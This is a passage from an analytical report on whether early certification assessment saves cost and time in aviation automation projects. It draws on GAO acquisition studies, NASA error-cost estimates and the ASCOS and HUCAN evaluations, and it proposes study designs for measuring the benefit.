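A programme with less cost growth does not necessarily cost less in total, however. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million on a technology before a weapons programme adopts it, and the programme then meets its own estimate of $100 million. A rival programme skips the laboratory work, estimates $90 million and spends $120 million. The first programme has no cost growth and the rival has 33 per cent, but both weapons cost $120 million in total.

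GAO has also studied particular management practices. The one most like early certification work is the preliminary design review, in which engineers check a proposed design against its requirements. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020), programmes that completed this review before system development had a 13.1 per cent fall in unit costs and an 11.6 per cent growth in schedules. In programmes that did not, unit costs rose by 33.6 per cent and schedules grew by 46.3 per cent. Programmes that tested a complete prototype by a later design review also had shorter delays. Starting with mature technology was not among the three practices that GAO listed as statistically significant that year.

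The samples behind such results are small. GAO described its 2018 analysis of eight practices in 15 programmes as exploratory, and had added only two programmes by 2019. If none of the eight practices made a difference and the tests were independent, there would still be a 34 per cent chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Chance alone is much less likely to produce three significant results, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Defense One (2022) cites smaller GAO figures for the preliminary design review, with reductions of 36 per cent in cost growth and 31 per cent in schedule growth.

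Good management may also explain why some programmes are better at both holding reviews on time and controlling costs. Contract type is a less likely explanation, since GAO found no clear link between contract types and outcomes in 21 programmes.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of certification, because a sensor can be mature even if nobody has checked it against any certification objective. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes on a fast-track route had begun with immature technology, and recommended that such programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. HUCAN's advice differs, since its assessments mostly take place while the technology is still immature. GAO's figures therefore support solving technical problems before committing to a product, but they don't show that certification objectives are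 a good way to find those problems.

### How the cost of an error grows

Engineers often justify early checks with studies of what it costs to correct an error at different stages. In a 2004 NASA study, Stecklein and colleagues set the cost of correcting an error in the requirements at 1 unit if the team finds it while still writing them. They estimated how much more it would cost later:

| Stage at which the team finds the error | Relative cost |
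|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3 to 8 |
| Construction | 7 to 16 |
| Integration and testing | 21 to 78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The researchers worked largely from the development costs of projects resembling a large spacecraft, a military aircraft and a small satellite, and did not follow a set of real errors from discovery to repair.

Menzies and colleagues examined the records of 171 software projects and reported in 2017 that problems left unnoticed for longer did not generally take longer to fix.

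Both results could be right, because programmers can often change code quickly at any stage, while a spacecraft team may have to rebuild hardware. In certified automation, the code may be quick to change, but much of the cost of a late change comes from replacing evidence. For example, ISA's developers could make a changed runway order blink for 20 seconds instead of 10 by editing one number. But they would have to repeat the trials with controllers, and if they had already applied for approval, the authority would have to review the new results.

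These studies don't isolate the effect of early certification work either. Errors found only in late testing may be difficult ones that would have been expensive to fix at any stage. The NASA figures also estimate how much is saved by finding an error early, but not how likely that is to happen.

### What early assessment costs

Staff time is the most obvious cost of early assessment. Specialists in safety, human factors and law have to learn a design that may change within weeks, and their conclusions may soon be out of date. Experts told GAO that even a technology readiness rating stays valid for only one to six months.

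Much of the assessment work also goes into designs that teams later drop. If ten projects each spend 75 person-days on assessment and three reach approval, the other seven account for 525 of the 750 person-days. Some of that effort is worthwhile, because an assessment may persuade a team to stop.

The usual advice is to begin with light methods and keep fuller ones for designs that go forward. HUCAN's toolbox allows this, since a team can use safety scanning from TRL 1 but needs HRL 5 for simulations with real operators. GAO similarly suggests inexpensive self-assessments between major decisions, with a full assessment before an organisation commits large sums. But a light method may miss an expensive problem. ISA's safety scan raised complacency as a topic, but it could not show how many false alarms controllers would miss.

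Early assessment may also push a team towards whatever is easiest to certify. The storm tool's developers might choose level 2A over 2B because it has fewer objectives, even if a tool that acted first would keep more aircraft out of storms. This bias sometimes helps, since a simpler design is often safer, but it does harm when a team rejects an option before gathering any evidence on it. In 2025 GAO warned of a related problem in weapons programmes, which can become locked into rigid requirements that cause delays.

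A team can reduce this risk by assessing two or three options lightly before it chooses one. It should also record which objective counted against each rejected option, so that it can reconsider if the authority changes the rules. Following GAO's advice to develop immature technology separately could also help. For example, the storm team could release a modest level 2A tool while a research group continued to study level 2B.

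Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Developers may write whatever satisfies the list and leave the design unchanged, especially if their funding depends on the result. GAO warns that contractors may be too optimistic about their technology before they win a contract. Lanzi and colleagues argue that HUCAN goes beyond box-ticking because it weighs several performance areas against each other. But a team can be as generous with ratings as with yes-or-no answers. A funder could check what the assessments have changed. If ten in a row have led to no design change, new test or abandoned option, they are probably a formality.

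### What ASCOS found in 2015

ASCOS, the European project that preceded HUCAN, aimed to make certification more flexible and efficient. It proposed 11 stages, from defining a change to monitoring it in service. The applicant would argue that the change was acceptably safe for the whole aviation system, including airlines, airports and air traffic control. Separate claims would cover the specification, the design, the implementation, the move into service and continued operation.

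The project tried this approach on its four cases: drone failures, aircraft recovery, surveillance and de-icing. The drone was a cargo aircraft about the size of an Airbus A320. *WP4 Final Report* (Roelen, van der Geest and colleagues, 2015) describes the recovery system as hypothetical. The de-icing case assumed new rules that would make the company responsible for its own safety.

No team went beyond the sixth stage, which comes before implementation. The surveillance team stopped after the fourth because it had no design to assess.

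In *Evaluation of certification case studies*, Roelen, Wever and colleagues (2015) most valued the attention to the whole aviation system. Before it had a certification plan, every team identified other organisations that its change would affect and hazards that might arise there. For example, the aircraft recovery team considered whether controllers might receive too many alerts when they were busy.

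They had more doubts about the safety argument. All four teams found it laborious to construct, and people without training found it hard to follow. In two cases the detailed claims added little to the general ones. The approach was too burdensome for the de-icing company, whose difficulties were mainly organisational, and it offered little benefit for aircraft systems, where well-developed methods already existed.

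The evaluators rated the approach on a five-point scale from very low to very high, once for mainly prescriptive rules and once for performance-based rules:

| Area | Prescriptive rules | Performance-based rules |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: less effort to obtain a certificate | Low | High |
| Soundness: attention to neglected hazards | High | High |
| Coordination between fields of aviation | High | High |
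| Compatibility with existing approaches | High | High |
| Help with innovative products | Neutral | High |
| Acceptability to applicants and authorities | Not rated | Not rated |
| Flexibility | Low | High |

The low rating for efficiency reflects the extra effort teams experienced. The high rating is closer to a forecast, because the evaluators could not verify the benefits under performance-based rules. They thought that considering the whole aviation system early might lower the final cost, but Roelen and colleagues say the cases could not test this. They were more definite that the start was more complex and required more management and communication.

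Two of the organisations behind this evaluation, Deep Blue and the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, later worked on HUCAN. More than ten years after ASCOS, no one has yet measured how much time and money early assessment saves.

### How to measure the benefit

The most convincing study would be an experiment in which a funder such as SESAR randomly divided new projects at TRL 2 or 3 into two groups. Projects in one group would receive money for early certification work, and those in the other would receive the same amount to spend on development however they chose. Researchers would follow every project until approval or cancellation and record its total cost, its duration and the time spent on redesign. They would have to include cancelled projects, because stopping hopeless ones early may be one of the largest sources of savings.

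An experiment comparing redesign costs with and without early assessment would have to be very large, because costs vary so much between projects. If the standard deviation of those costs is as large as the average, researchers would need about 175 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Even if early assessment halved the costs, they would need 63 in each group. Aviation research is unlikely to provide that many comparable projects, and the results could take more than a decade.

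A cheaper study would use past projects. Researchers would collect the documents that teams wrote at about TRL 4, then find out which serious problems appeared later and what they cost to fix. Assessors who did not know what had happened would apply HUCAN's procedure to the early documents.

Suppose they found 12 out of 20 problems that had caused late redesigns. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 39 to 78 per cent. If half of all projects contained one such problem, an assessment would have a 19 to 39 per cent chance of finding one. The 75-day assessment in the earlier example needed a chance of more than 30 per cent, which falls inside that range, so 20 problems would be too few to show whether it would save time overall. Researchers would also have to count warnings about problems that never appeared, since each might have led a real team into a needless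 redesign.
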